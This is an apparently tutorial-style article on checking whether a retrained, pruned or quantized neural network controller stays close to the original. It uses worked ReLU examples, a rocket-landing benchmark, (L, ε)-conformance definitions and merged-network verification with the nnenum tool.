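# Checking whether a changed neural controller still behaves like the original

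## A neural controller, its changed copy and the loop they run in

A neural controller is a neural network that reads the state of a physical system, such as the height and speed of a landing rocket, and outputs a control action, such as an amount of thrust. Engineers often change a controller after verifying it or trying it in the field. They train it on new data, delete some of its weights, or round the weights so that the network fits on a small chip. Equivalence checking, sometimes called conformance checking, establishes how far the changed controller's outputs can lie from the original's. A successful check produces a mathematical proof that covers every input in a stated region, and a failed check can produce an input on which the two controllers differ too much.

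### A ReLU network by hand

Most of the controllers in this literature are feed-forward networks, which pass their inputs through a series of layers in one direction. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants called biases and applies an activation function. The usual activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

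A network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output is small enough to compute on paper:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(−2x₁ + x₂ + 1)
- y = 3h₁ − h₂ + 0.5

For the input (2, 1), the first neuron receives 1 and outputs 1. The second receives −2 and outputs 0. The network's output is therefore 3.5.

If x₁ stays between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1, the first neuron always receives a positive number and the second always a negative one, so the network reduces to y = 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5. If both inputs range from 0 to 3, either neuron may be on or off. Das, Ugare and colleagues call a neuron unstable when the computed range of its input runs from below zero to above it (*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, 2026). Each on/off pattern gives a different linear formula, and n unstable neurons allow up to 2ⁿ patterns, which accounts for much of the difficulty of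 proving anything about ReLU networks.

### Plant, controller and closed loop

A controller steers a physical system called the plant. Engineers represent the plant by a function F, which gives the next state from the current state and the control action. The basic definitions here follow *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers* (Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar, 2024), in which time advances in steps. At step k, the controller K reads the state x(k) and outputs the action u(k) = K(x(k)). The plant then moves to the state x(k+1) = F(x(k), u(k)), which the controller reads at the next step. The plant and controller together form a closed loop. An execution is the sequence of states x(0), x(1), x(2), ... that the loop produces from one starting state. The reachable set at step k contains the state x(k) of every execution that begins in a given set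 of starting states.

A loop is safe up to a given step if it cannot reach, by that step, any state the engineer has marked as unsafe. Computing the exact set of reachable states is often infeasible, so tools compute a larger set that certainly contains it. If the larger set contains no unsafe states, the loop is safe up to that step. If it contains any, the check is inconclusive. As Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, a controller that fails certification is not necessarily unsafe.

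Researchers mostly use modest plants as test cases. In *Verification of Closed-loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2019) collected several, including a pendulum balanced on a cart (controlled by a network with 10 hidden neurons), a quadrotor (two hidden layers of 20) and a car's cruise control (up to ten hidden layers of 20). They argue that engineers have to verify a controller together with its plant, because a property of the network alone does not determine how the loop behaves. In their worked example, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the cruise control must keep a safe distance for five seconds. Proving this for a network with five hidden layers took about 305 seconds on a desktop computer.

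### How a controller changes

Further training lets a controller take in new data. Habeeb's doctoral thesis, *Reasoning about Safety of Camera-Based Neural Network Controlled Systems*, describes this as a strength of neural networks that also complicates their certification. Engineers also retrain networks to remove faults. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, mention fine-tuning a network on inputs it gets wrong. But training can change the controller's behaviour everywhere, so a repair in one place may cause a failure in another. Kresse and colleagues give this as a reason for patching controllers locally instead.

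Pruning sets selected weights to zero, which changes each one by exactly its own size. Shamrai (2025), in *Closed-Form Robustness Bounds for Second-Order Pruning of Neural Controller Policies*, motivates pruning on the grounds that controllers with millions of weights do not suit the memory and timing limits of embedded microcontrollers. The crudest rule deletes the smallest weights. Second-order methods estimate how much deleting each weight would shift a layer's output, and delete those that have the least effect. Shamrai warns that even a small change of this kind can travel through the network, alter the control signal and degrade safety.

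Rounding to fewer bits, or quantization, stores each weight as a small whole number times a fixed step. With a step of 0.25, a weight of 0.37 becomes 0.25. No weight moves by more than half a step unless it lies outside the range the format can hold. Quantization lets a controller run fast on little power, which matters when it has little time to act. *Learning Quantized Continuous Controllers for Integer Hardware* (Kresse and Lampert, 2025) gives the example of nuclear fusion, where a controller has at most 100 microseconds per decision. On five simulated movement tasks, the paper's controllers with 2 or 3 bits per weight earned about as much reward as full-precision ones.

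Kresse and Lampert, however, trained those controllers with the rounding already in place, which often works better than rounding a finished network, and no full-precision original with nearly the same weights exists. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) analyses quantized networks in which the output of every hidden neuron is also rounded, so they differ from the originals in more than their weights.

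Distillation departs furthest from the original network. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the actions of a large "teacher", and the designer can choose the student's size to suit the hardware, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains. The student has its own architecture, so there is no sensible way to subtract its weights from the teacher's.

Weight noise is an artificial change that researchers use in experiments because they know its exact size. For each weight and bias, Habeeb and colleagues randomly add or subtract the same fixed value. Suppose we add 0.1 to every weight and bias in the small network above, including the first neuron's bias of zero. For the input (2, 1), the first neuron now outputs 1.4 and the second still outputs 0, so y = 3.1 × 1.4 + 0.6 = 4.94, compared with 3.5 in the original network.

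Three quantities are easy to confuse. The weight change p is the amount by which individual weights and biases differ, here 0.1. The tolerance ε is the largest output difference the engineer permits. The actual difference of 1.44 exceeds a tolerance of 1 but, on this one input, is within a tolerance of 1.5. The input difference δ is the distance between the inputs given to the two networks, which has been zero so far. If the original receives (2, 1) and the noisy copy receives (2.1, 1), then δ is 0.1 and the outputs differ by about 1.78.

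### Why compare new with old

An engineer could ignore the old controller and verify the new one from scratch, but one objection is the amount of computation this takes. Ugare and colleagues observe that a complete verifier ordinarily has to start over after even a slight modification, and that developers therefore still judge networks mainly by their accuracy on test data.

Writing down everything a network should do, so that it can be verified, is a hard problem that nobody has more than partly solved. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that equivalence is comparatively easy to specify, because the old network serves as the specification. This is attractive when engineers trust a controller after long use but have no complete list of its requirements.

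For controllers in a loop, Habeeb and colleagues aim more specifically to transfer a safety proof from the original loop to the new one. Suppose the original loop stays at least a distance α from every unsafe state for k steps. If the new loop's states provably stay less than α from the original loop's over those steps, the new loop is also safe for those k steps. This avoids repeating the computationally intensive reachability analysis done for the original.

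Faster re-verification is an alternative to comparing the two networks. IVAN, a tool by Ugare and colleagues, checks the new network against the original property but reuses the case distinctions that worked in the old proof. It ran on average 2.4 times as fast as the baseline on image classifiers, and 3.8 times as fast on networks for aircraft collision avoidance. Das and colleagues found that a related technique, which stores intermediate results of one proof for use in others, slowed verification in some settings. Both approaches also need a written property to check, which an engineer may not have.

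### Proof, counterexample and timeout

A sound method never certifies a false claim. Given enough time, a complete method decides every case by returning either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input that violates the claim. Many sound methods enclose a network's possible outputs in a simpler, larger shape and then check the shape. This is quick, but the enclosure may be too coarse to establish a true claim, and then the method is incomplete.

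Complete tools also often begin with a coarse enclosure. If the enclosure contains a forbidden output, the tool checks the offending point against the real network. If the network reproduces the violation, the claim is false. Otherwise the point is a spurious counterexample caused by the coarse enclosure, and the tool splits the problem into cases, for example one where a neuron is on and one where it is off. Ugare and colleagues note that splitting every neuron makes the analysis exact but takes 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. On many problems, good tools need only a small fraction of these cases. On others they reach the time limit without determining whether the claim is true or false.

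Habeeb and colleagues use a tool called nnenum, which searches for a violation. It returns "sat" (satisfiable) if it finds one and "unsat" if none exists. These names can mislead, because "unsat" is the desired result.

Running both controllers on many sample inputs is cheaper than any of this, and a single bad sample is enough to refute a claim of closeness. Samples cannot prove one. Imagine a controller with one input, and a changed copy whose output equals the original's plus

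10·ReLU(x) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 10·ReLU(x − 1).

The added term is zero at every whole number, so a test at the whole numbers from 0 to 60 finds no difference between the two controllers, even though they differ by 5 at x = 0.5. Three extra neurons are enough to produce a difference that this test misses. A finer grid would catch this spike but miss a narrower one. A bound on how steeply the outputs can change between samples (a Lipschitz constant) would limit how much the controllers could differ there, but that bound would also have to be proved.

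### The rocket-landing system

Habeeb and colleagues try out their method on a simple model of a rocket that must brake before it reaches the ground. The state x has two components: the position, which is the distance from the ground, and the velocity, which is positive on the way down. The controller reads both and outputs a thrust u. The plant is linear,

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k), with A = [[1, −0.001], [0, 1]] and B = [0, −0.1].

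In each step the position falls by a thousandth of the velocity, and the velocity falls by a tenth of the thrust. The model contains no gravity, so a rocket without thrust keeps its velocity. From position 60 and velocity 40, a thrust of 2 leads to (59.96, 39.8). A second controller that outputs 2.5 in the same state brings its rocket to (59.96, 39.75). After this step the two controllers receive different states, and δ is 0.05. The steps are short, so a rocket at a constant velocity of 40 takes 1,500 of them to fall from position 60 to 0.

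A variant of the plant replaces both 1s in the matrix A with 0.8. Habeeb and colleagues added it because their theoretical bound on the distance between two executions can behave quite differently there. It makes little physical sense, since the position shrinks by a fifth at every step whatever the rocket does, so it is best read as a mathematical test case.

The controllers were trained with deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. In reinforcement learning, a network learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Each training run started at a random position between 50 and 60 and a random velocity between 40 and 55, and stopped once either value reached zero. The reward encouraged safe landings but did not guarantee them. It decreased as height and speed increased, and it included 10,000 points for reaching the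 ground with zero velocity and a penalty of 500 for hitting the ground at speed or stopping in mid-air.

The five main networks all have two inputs and one output:

| Network | Hidden layers | Hidden neurons in total |
|---|---|---|
| N_1 | 500, 400, 300 | 1,200 |
| N_2 | 500, 400 | 900 |
| N_3 | 500, 400, 300, 200 | 1,400 |
| N_4 | 500, 400, 300, 200, 100 | 1,500 |
| N_5 | 500, 400, 300, 200, 100, 100 | 1,600 |

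Habeeb and colleagues trained these five separately, with different architectures. None is a retrained, pruned or rounded copy of another, and no weight change p turns one into another. Comparing N_1 with N_2 therefore means comparing two independent solutions to the same task, whereas the work is motivated by small updates to a single controller.

The experiments also use three other sets of networks. The first comes from a published benchmark on aircraft collision avoidance. Its networks have three inputs, five hidden layers of 20 neurons and nine outputs, and Habeeb and colleagues compared eight pairs of them. To study the effect of size, they trained rocket controllers with five hidden layers of equal width, from 5 to 500 neurons per layer. They named these networks after their width, so the label N_5 refers to two different networks. To study the effect of p, they built a tiny network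 by hand, with four layers of two neurons, and made four noisy copies of it. This last set is the only one for which they made changed copies of an original, and it contains no trained rocket controller.

For the five main networks, the checks cover positions from 0 to 60 and velocities from 0 to 40. Training runs began at velocities between 40 and 55, so nearly all of them started outside the region where Habeeb and colleagues compared the controllers.

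## Choosing what counts as equivalent

Before checking whether two controllers are close, an engineer has to decide what "close" means, which depends mainly on the kind of output. The rocket controller outputs a thrust, and a slightly different thrust has a slightly different effect. A collision-avoidance network outputs a score for each of several advisories, such as "climb" or "descend", and the system issues the advisory with the best score. A tiny change in the scores may have no effect, or it may reverse the advice.

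### Equal and nearly equal outputs

Two networks are strictly equivalent if they give exactly the same output for every input in the stated region. Their weights can still differ. In the small network from the previous section, we can double the two weights leading into the first hidden neuron and halve the weight leading out of it, from 3 to 1.5. The function stays the same because ReLU(2z) = 2·ReLU(z). Retraining, pruning and rounding rarely produce changes that cancel exactly, so strict equivalence is too demanding for most changed controllers.

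ε-equivalence allows a margin. Two networks f and g are ε-equivalent on a region X if

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in X.

Both networks receive the same input, so δ is zero. This definition suits a continuous control signal, as long as we look at one input at a time. Eleftheriadis, Kekatos and colleagues (2022), in *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers*, call it (p, ε)-approximate equivalence. Their p identifies the distance measure and is unrelated to the weight change.

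Approximate notions of equivalence need not be transitive. If controller B is within 0.1 of A, and C is within 0.1 of B, we know only that C is within 0.2 of A. After ten updates, each checked against its predecessor with a tolerance of 0.1, the controller may be as much as 1.0 away from the version engineers originally verified. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, 2016) proves a comparable result for the behaviour of whole systems, where error margins accumulate from one version to the next. It is safer to compare every new version with the original.

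### Choosing among advisories

When a controller chooses among discrete options, the ranking of its outputs matters more than their values. Two networks are Top-1 equivalent if they rank the same output highest for every input in the region. Eleftheriadis and colleagues extend this to the k highest outputs in order, which would matter if a system used its second choice when the first was unavailable. They break ties in favour of the output listed first. Without such a rule, two networks with identical scores could issue different advisories.

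Neither ε-equivalence nor Top-1 equivalence implies the other. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by 0.02 in each place but select different advisories. Multiplying every score by 100 changes the scores greatly but selects the same advisories. However, if ε-equivalence means that no score changes by more than ε, it preserves the choice wherever the original's top score leads by more than 2ε, because at worst the top score falls by ε and another rises by ε.

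Near the boundary between two advisories there is no clear winner, and almost any change to the network moves the boundary a little. Teuber and colleagues therefore consider Top-1 equivalence typically impossible to prove over large regions. They propose a confidence-based version instead, following *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (2024), which introduced automated proofs of confidence-based robustness and fairness. Confidence here comes from the softmax function, which turns the raw scores z₁, z₂, ... into positive numbers that add up to 1:

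softmax(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + ...).

The new network must choose the same output as the original wherever the original's highest softmax value is at least a threshold c ≥ 1/2. Teuber and colleagues call this threshold δ, but it is unrelated to the input difference δ.

A confident original always has a clear winner. If output i has a softmax value of at least c, then the sum of exp(zⱼ − zᵢ) over all rivals j is at most (1 − c)/c. Each term in the sum is positive, so each is at most (1 − c)/c as well, and therefore

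zᵢ − zⱼ ≥ ln(c/(1 − c)) for every rival j.

At a confidence of 0.9, the highest raw score exceeds every other by at least ln 9, or about 2.2. By the 2ε rule, the new network makes the same choice on all these inputs if no raw score changes by more than 1.09.

This guarantee relies on the original network's estimate of its confidence, which may be poor. It also excludes inputs on which the network has low confidence, and in collision avoidance a wrong advisory may do the most harm in those cases.

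Suppose two closed loops start in the same state, their controllers are fully Top-1 equivalent over a region containing that state, and the plant receives only the selected advisory. Both controllers select the same advisory, so both plants move to the same next state and the controllers again receive the same input. The two executions therefore coincide for as long as they stay in the region. After a single disagreement, the states may separate quickly.

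Some systems have both continuous and discrete outputs. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi use the example of a thermostat, which has a temperature and ON and OFF commands. They build on an earlier definition in which two signals are (τ, ε)-close if every point of one has a counterpart in the other within time τ and distance ε. Under that definition, two systems' temperature curves could count as close even if only one system issued an OFF command. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi encode each command as a signal that is zero when the command is absent and infinite when it occurs, so a missing command exceeds any distance tolerance. A command may still come early or late by up to τ.

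### Right wherever the old network was right

The definitions so far count every departure from the original beyond the tolerance as a violation, even one that repairs a fault. Baninajjar, Rezine and Aminifar (2025), in *Formal Local Implication Between Two Neural Networks*, define a one-sided alternative. The old network implies the new one on a region if the new network is correct on every input there for which the old one is correct. Where the old network is wrong, the new one may do anything. Their motivating cases are medical networks pruned, rounded or distilled to run on wearable devices, for example to detect epileptic seizures.

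One way to prove an implication is to compare the two networks' margins. A network's margin is the raw score of the correct class minus the raw score of a rival class. If the new network's margin is at least as large as the old one's for every rival and every input in the region, then the new network is right whenever the old one is. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, if the old network's margin is 5 and the new one's is 3, both are right but the proof fails. Implication is transitive, so errors do not build up over a series of updates.

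The difficulty for controllers is knowing the correct decision. Baninajjar and colleagues work in small regions around data samples, where each sample's label gives the correct decision. But a continuous thrust usually has no single correct value. An engineer could count any thrust within an acceptable range as correct, but would then have to specify that range for every state. Avoiding this kind of specification was one reason for comparing the two networks.

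### Different inputs after one step

ε-equivalence is less useful in a closed loop than it may seem. In the earlier rocket example, thrusts of 2 and 2.5, which are consistent with a tolerance of 0.5, led to velocities of 39.8 and 39.75, so the controllers received different inputs at the next step. ε-equivalence limits how much the controllers differ at 39.8, and how much they differ at 39.75, but not how much one controller at 39.8 differs from the other at 39.75. If the original's thrust changes by 5 between these two velocities, the thrusts at the second step can differ by as much as 5.5.

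Control theorists already had a notion of closeness that lasts over time, called approximate bisimulation. In *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, Girard and Pappas (2007) argue that exact equivalence is restrictive and not robust for systems that interact with the physical world, and they develop approximate versions. An approximate bisimulation pairs states of two systems. Paired states must look the same to within a distance ε, and for every move one system makes, the other must have a move that leads to another pair. Girard and Pappas explain in *Approximate Bisimulations for Constrained Linear Systems* that the distance between the systems' observable behaviour therefore stays at most ε.

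Habeeb and colleagues consider this too strong for neural controllers because, as they read it, the outputs of the two networks must be within ε whenever the inputs are. Even two identical copies of the controller f(x) = 3x fail this test, since inputs ε apart give outputs 3ε apart. But this reading leaves out the plant. If the plant damps differences strongly enough, the states of two loops can stay within ε of each other even with a controller this steep.

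*Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks and Application to Assured Neural Network Compression* (Xiang and Shao, 2022) gives the same term a weaker meaning. It applies the term to feed-forward networks and sets the distance to infinity if the inputs differ, so only comparisons on a shared input count. Its "approximate bisimulation error" is the largest output difference on any shared input, which is the smallest ε for which the networks are ε-equivalent. The paper's formal definition takes the largest valid ε, but every larger value is valid too, so this must be a slip. The formula used later in the paper gives the right quantity. Because this version doesn't cover the next step of a loop, readers should check which meaning a neural network paper uses.

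### (L, ε)-conformance

Habeeb and colleagues let the permitted output difference grow with the input difference. Two controllers K₁ and K₂ are (L, ε)-conformant on a region X if

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε for all x₁ and x₂ in X.

They arrive at this form by considering two linear controllers, K₁(x) = A₁x + b₁ and K₂(x) = A₂x + b₂, for which

‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖A₁‖·‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ‖(A₁ − A₂)x₂‖ + ‖b₁ − b₂‖.

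The first term on the right depends on how steep the controller is, which L is meant to cover, and how far apart the inputs are. The other two depend on how much the controllers' coefficients differ, which ε is meant to cover. Of the definitions discussed here, this one best suits a continuous control signal in a loop, since it still applies after the states have separated. It is less suitable for discrete advisories. Habeeb and colleagues used it on the collision-avoidance networks, but a bound on how much the networks' nine scores differ does not establish that both networks select the same advisory.

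Conformance and ε-equivalence are closely related. If x₁ = x₂, the term with L disappears, so (L, ε)-conformance implies ε-equivalence with the same ε. In the other direction we need one more fact, a Lipschitz constant for one of the networks. Suppose K₁ has Lipschitz constant L on the region and the two networks are ε-equivalent there. Going from K₁(x₁) to K₂(x₂) by way of K₁(x₂), the triangle inequality gives

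‖K₁(x₁) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖K₁(x₁) − K₁(x₂)‖ + ‖K₁(x₂) − K₂(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε.

If K₂ is the network with the known constant, the same argument works with K₂(x₁) as the intermediate value. Only one of the two networks needs a known constant, so an engineer can compute it once for the original controller and reuse it for every later version.

We can try this on the small network and its noisy copy, with x₁ between 2 and 3 and x₂ between 0 and 1 (here x₁ and x₂ are the two components of one input). The second hidden neuron is off in both networks throughout this region, so

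- original: y = 3x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5
- noisy copy: y = 3.41x₁ − 2.79x₂ + 0.91

The copy's output is higher by 0.41x₁ + 0.21x₂ + 0.41, which reaches its maximum of 1.85 at (3, 1). The networks are therefore ε-equivalent with ε = 1.85. If we measure input distance as the sum of the differences in the two components, the original has a Lipschitz constant of 3, so the pair is (3, 1.85)-conformant. For the inputs (2, 1) and (2.1, 1), this means the outputs can differ by up to 0.3 + 1.85 = 2.15, and they actually differ by about 1.78.

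### When L is too small

An engineer who does not know the Lipschitz constant may choose L too low and then need a larger ε to compensate. For example, two controllers that both compute f(x) = 3x on the interval from 0 to 10 give the outputs 30 and 0 for the inputs 10 and 0. With L = 1, conformance requires 30 ≤ 1·10 + ε, so ε must be at least 20 even though the controllers are identical. With L = 2, ε must be at least 10. With L = 3, any positive ε is enough.

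A large ε therefore does not necessarily mean that the networks differ. For a given pair and region, the smallest valid ε falls or stays level as L rises. It never falls below the largest output difference on a shared input, and it reaches that minimum by the time L equals the Lipschitz constant of either network. An ε-equivalence check finds this minimum directly, so it is worth running alongside any conformance check. If the two inputs in a conformance counterexample are identical, the networks differ by at least ε at that input. If the inputs are far apart, the cause may just be a steep controller.

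Habeeb and colleagues set L = 1 in most of their rocket experiments and describe the choice as arbitrary. They also found that the smallest possible L gave the tightest bound on how far two executions can separate. A small L is therefore a good choice for bounding executions, but the resulting ε is a poor measure of how much a controller has changed.

Part of the problem is that the definition covers all pairs of inputs in the region, including pairs so far apart that two loops starting from the same state may never produce them. An engineer could limit the comparison to inputs at most a distance d apart. For f(x) = 3x with L = 1 and d = 0.1, the smallest valid ε falls from 20 to 0.2. The engineer would then have to show separately that the states of the two loops stay within d of each other.

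### Norm and region

Eleftheriadis and colleagues consider three norms, each of which turns a list of differences into a single number. If a changed controller's two outputs differ from the original's by 0.3 and 0.4, the 1-norm adds the differences to give 0.7, the Euclidean norm gives 0.5, and the maximum norm gives 0.4. For a controller with one output, such as the rocket's thrust, all three give the same number. With nine outputs that each differ by 0.1, the 1-norm gives 0.9 and the maximum norm gives 0.1, so a tolerance means little without its norm.

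The maximum norm suits actuators that each have their own limit, and the 1-norm suits actuators that draw on a shared supply, such as fuel. For advisories, the winner must lead by more than 2ε under the maximum norm to be sure of staying the winner, but a lead of more than ε is enough under the 1-norm, because the fall in the winner's score and the rise in a rival's can't add up to more than ε.

The inputs also need a norm. Habeeb and colleagues use the 1-norm, so for the rocket a one-unit difference in position counts as much as a one-unit difference in velocity. Measuring position in other units would change δ and the L that the controllers need. Dividing each input by its typical range first makes L easier to interpret.

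The choice of region can matter even more. If x₁ in the small network ranges from 2 to 10 instead of 2 to 3, the largest output difference rises from 1.85 to 4.72 with the same weights. A small region makes small tolerances easier to prove, but the proof then covers fewer states. In one of their collision-avoidance experiments, Habeeb and colleagues used a box only 4, 3 and 1 units wide in its three inputs. For a closed loop, the region should contain every state that either the original or the new loop can visit. The engineer may know the original loop's reachable set but usually not the new one's, so the region should extend somewhat beyond the original set, and the engineer should later check that the new loop stays inside the region.

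### Deriving a tolerance from the actuator and the plant

An actuator's limits narrow the range of sensible values for the tolerance ε. If a thruster can set its thrust only in steps of 0.01, two almost identical commands can still produce thrusts one step apart, so an ε far below 0.01 is of little use. ε also has to be smaller than the actuator's whole range. Eleftheriadis and colleagues test networks whose final function clips every output to between −1 and 1. Two such outputs can differ by at most 2, so any two of these networks would meet a tolerance of 2 or more on a single output.

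Many actuators clip commands to a fixed range. If the maximum thrust is 10, the commands 12 and 15 have the same effect, but comparing the raw outputs would show a difference of 3. The engineer can add the clipping to both networks before the check, since limiting u to the range from a to b is the same as computing a + ReLU(u − a) − ReLU(u − b).

Within this range, the tolerance should depend on how much error the plant can take. Suppose an engineer has proved that the original loop stays safe as long as the delivered thrust is never off by more than 0.5. If the thruster itself may be off by up to 0.2, the controllers' outputs can differ by up to 0.3.

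ε-equivalence can be enough to show that the new control loop stays safe. In any state x, the new controller's action equals the old controller's action plus an error of at most ε, so we can treat the new loop as the old loop with a disturbance. If no disturbance of that size can push the old loop out of a set of safe states, the new loop cannot leave the set either. This holds even if the two loops' states drift apart, because the argument never compares separate executions. But it does require a proof that the old loop is robust to such disturbances, and a safety proof for the undisturbed loop is not enough.

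*Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (2021) considers networks that imitate model predictive control, a method that chooses each action by solving an optimization problem. The paper derives an error threshold from the plant and the optimization problem. If the network's worst-case error is below this threshold, the loop is stable despite the error and its states satisfy their constraints. The threshold is conservative, so a network whose error exceeds it may still behave well.

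For plants that evolve continuously in time, *Assured Neural Network Architectures for Control and Identification of Nonlinear Systems* (2021) gives an explicit condition. In the notation used here, it is

Kᵤ · ε · τ · exp((Kₓ + KᵤK)τ) < m.

Kₓ and Kᵤ are the plant's Lipschitz constants with respect to its state and the control action, K is the Lipschitz constant of the new controller, τ is the length of the time window, and m is the safety margin that the original loop leaves. Suppose Kₓ and Kᵤ are both 1, the window is 0.5 and the margin is 0.1. A controller with K = 3 must then stay within about 0.027 of the original, and one with K = 9 must stay within about 0.0013.

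## Exact checks on a joined network

Many existing tools can prove that the outputs of a single ReLU network stay out of a forbidden set. Habeeb and colleagues use these tools to compare two controllers by merging them into one larger network. The merged network takes one input for each controller and outputs the distance δ between the inputs and the distance γ between the controllers' outputs. The tools can then check (L, ε)-conformance by checking the outputs of this one network.

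### Building the merged network

The first step is to give both controllers the same number of layers, because each layer of the merged network passes values only to the next one. If one controller is shallower, Habeeb and colleagues pad it with copies of its last hidden layer. Each neuron in a copy receives the value of one neuron in the layer before, with weight 1 and bias 0. ReLU leaves this value unchanged because the output of a hidden ReLU neuron is never negative, so the padded controller computes the same function as before.

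The second step is to measure distances with ReLU neurons, using the identity

|a − b| = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a).

One of the two terms is always zero, and the other is the distance. For inputs or outputs with several components, the network adds the distances between corresponding components, which gives the 1-norm. Extra neurons could compute the maximum norm instead, because max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a), but not the Euclidean norm, which involves squares.

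The merged network applies this construction to the two inputs, which gives δ after two layers. One identity neuron per layer then carries δ forward while the controllers compute their outputs. The network applies the construction again to those two outputs to get γ. It has to carry δ to the end because the verifier, nnenum, takes a range for each input and a condition on the outputs, so a condition relating γ to δ needs both as outputs.

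The last step is to ask the verifier whether any pair of inputs gives

γ ≥ Lδ + ε.

An "unsat" answer proves conformance. The check is slightly stricter than the definition used so far, which allows γ to equal Lδ + ε.

The merged network for the rocket controllers N_1 and N_2 is a little larger than the two together. N_2 has one hidden layer fewer, so we pad it with a copy of its last hidden layer. This adds 400 neurons and brings the total from 2,100 hidden neurons to 2,500. The output neurons and the distance calculations add only 14 more. The padding neurons never receive a negative value, so they need no case distinctions, although a verifier that works with coarse bounds may not detect this. The merged network has four inputs instead of two, since the controllers may be in different states. To check only ε-equivalence, we can feed the same input to both controllers and leave out δ.

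An engineer can also join a network to a copy of itself. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* does this with the Marabou verifier to check properties that involve two inputs at once. If we join a controller to a copy of itself and get "unsat" for a very small ε, we have almost proved that L is a Lipschitz constant of that controller. We need such a constant to turn an ε-equivalence result into a conformance result, and we can use L if we add the small ε to the tolerance.

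### Two one-neuron controllers

Suppose the original controller is K₁(x) = ReLU(2x − 1) and the changed one is K₂(x) = ReLU(2.1x − 0.9), so the weight and the bias have each moved by p = 0.1. Both inputs range from 0 to 1. If the first controller receives a and the second receives b, the merged network has nine neurons:

- first layer: ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), K₁(a), K₂(b)
- second layer: δ, ReLU(K₁(a) − K₂(b)), ReLU(K₂(b) − K₁(a))
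- third layer: δ, γ

For a = 0.5 and b = 1, the first layer outputs 0, 0.5, 0 and 1.2. The second layer outputs 0.5, 0 and 1.2, and the third gives δ = 0.5 and γ = 1.2.

With L = 1 and ε = 0.5, this pair of inputs is a counterexample, because 1.2 is more than 0.5 + 0.5. With ε = 0.8, there is no counterexample, which we can prove by hand by looking at which controllers' neurons are on. K₁ is on when a is above 1/2, and K₂ is on when b is above 3/7.

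| K₁ | K₂ | Largest value of γ − δ | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | a = b |
| on | off | 0.43 | a = 1, b = 3/7 |
| off | on | 0.7 | a = 1/2, b = 1 |
| on | on | 0.7 | a = 1/2, b = 1 |

The difference γ − δ never exceeds 0.7, so every tolerance above 0.7 passes. The verifier would return "sat" at exactly 0.7. If we raise L to 2, the Lipschitz constant of K₁, every tolerance above 0.2 passes. The largest difference on a shared input is also 0.2, at x = 1.

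### Controllers with negative outputs

Habeeb and colleagues formally define the merged network with ReLU applied to every neuron, including the controllers' output neurons. This is harmless if the output is a thrust that is never negative, but it can produce a false certificate if the output is a steering angle, which can be negative.

Suppose we subtract 1.5 from the output of both controllers in the example. K₁ now ranges from −1.5 to −0.5 and K₂ from −1.5 to −0.3. A ReLU on the output turns all these values into zero, so γ is always zero and the check passes for any positive tolerance, even though the controllers still differ by 0.2 at x = 1.

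The simplest fix is to leave ReLU out of the controllers' output neurons and subtract the raw outputs. If the verifier requires ReLU everywhere, we can instead add the same constant to both outputs, large enough to make them positive over the whole region. The constant cancels in the subtraction. Negative inputs don't cause this problem, because the identity neurons carry only hidden values and distances, which can't be negative.

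Controllers with other activation functions need more changes. In a tanh network, for example, the padding neurons must have no activation function, and the verifier must be able to bound tanh. Most exact methods assume that a network is linear once we know which neurons are on, so they do not apply to tanh directly.

### How nnenum searches for a violation

nnenum sends whole sets of inputs through a network. It represents them as star sets, each of which consists of a centre c, a matrix G whose columns are directions, and a list P of linear constraints. The set contains every point c + Gα whose coefficients α satisfy P.

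A layer's weights W and biases b turn c into Wc + b and G into WG. The constraints stay the same, and the result is exact. The method finds the unstable ReLU neurons by solving linear programs, which maximize or minimize a linear expression subject to linear constraints. At each unstable neuron, it splits the set in two, one part for each sign of the neuron's input, and continues with each part separately.

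At the end of each path through these splits, δ and γ are linear in α, so one more linear program determines whether that part of the input region contains a violation. This method is called geometric path enumeration.

In the one-neuron example, the initial star set is the square of all pairs (a, b). K₁'s neuron splits it at a = 1/2 and K₂'s neuron splits both halves at b = 3/7, which produces the four cases in the table. The neurons that compute δ and γ split some of these cases again, where a = b or where the two outputs are equal. To limit the number of paths in larger networks, nnenum also uses coarse enclosures and splits only where they are inconclusive.

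Habeeb and colleagues ran nnenum on every pair of the five main rocket controllers, using a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. When a pair was not conformant, the tool usually found a violation within seconds, but proving conformance took longer. All eight pairs of collision-avoidance networks, each with 100 hidden neurons, took less than a second.

Other verifiers could run the same check. Habeeb and Prabhakar compared several of them on ε-equivalence, along with algorithms designed specifically for comparing networks, in work presented in June 2024 (NASA Formal Methods Symposium's *Program for Wednesday, June 5th* (2024)). According to the abstract of Habeeb's thesis, some of the tools were particularly effective. The rocket experiments, published later that year, all use nnenum.

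### Equivalence as a logical formula

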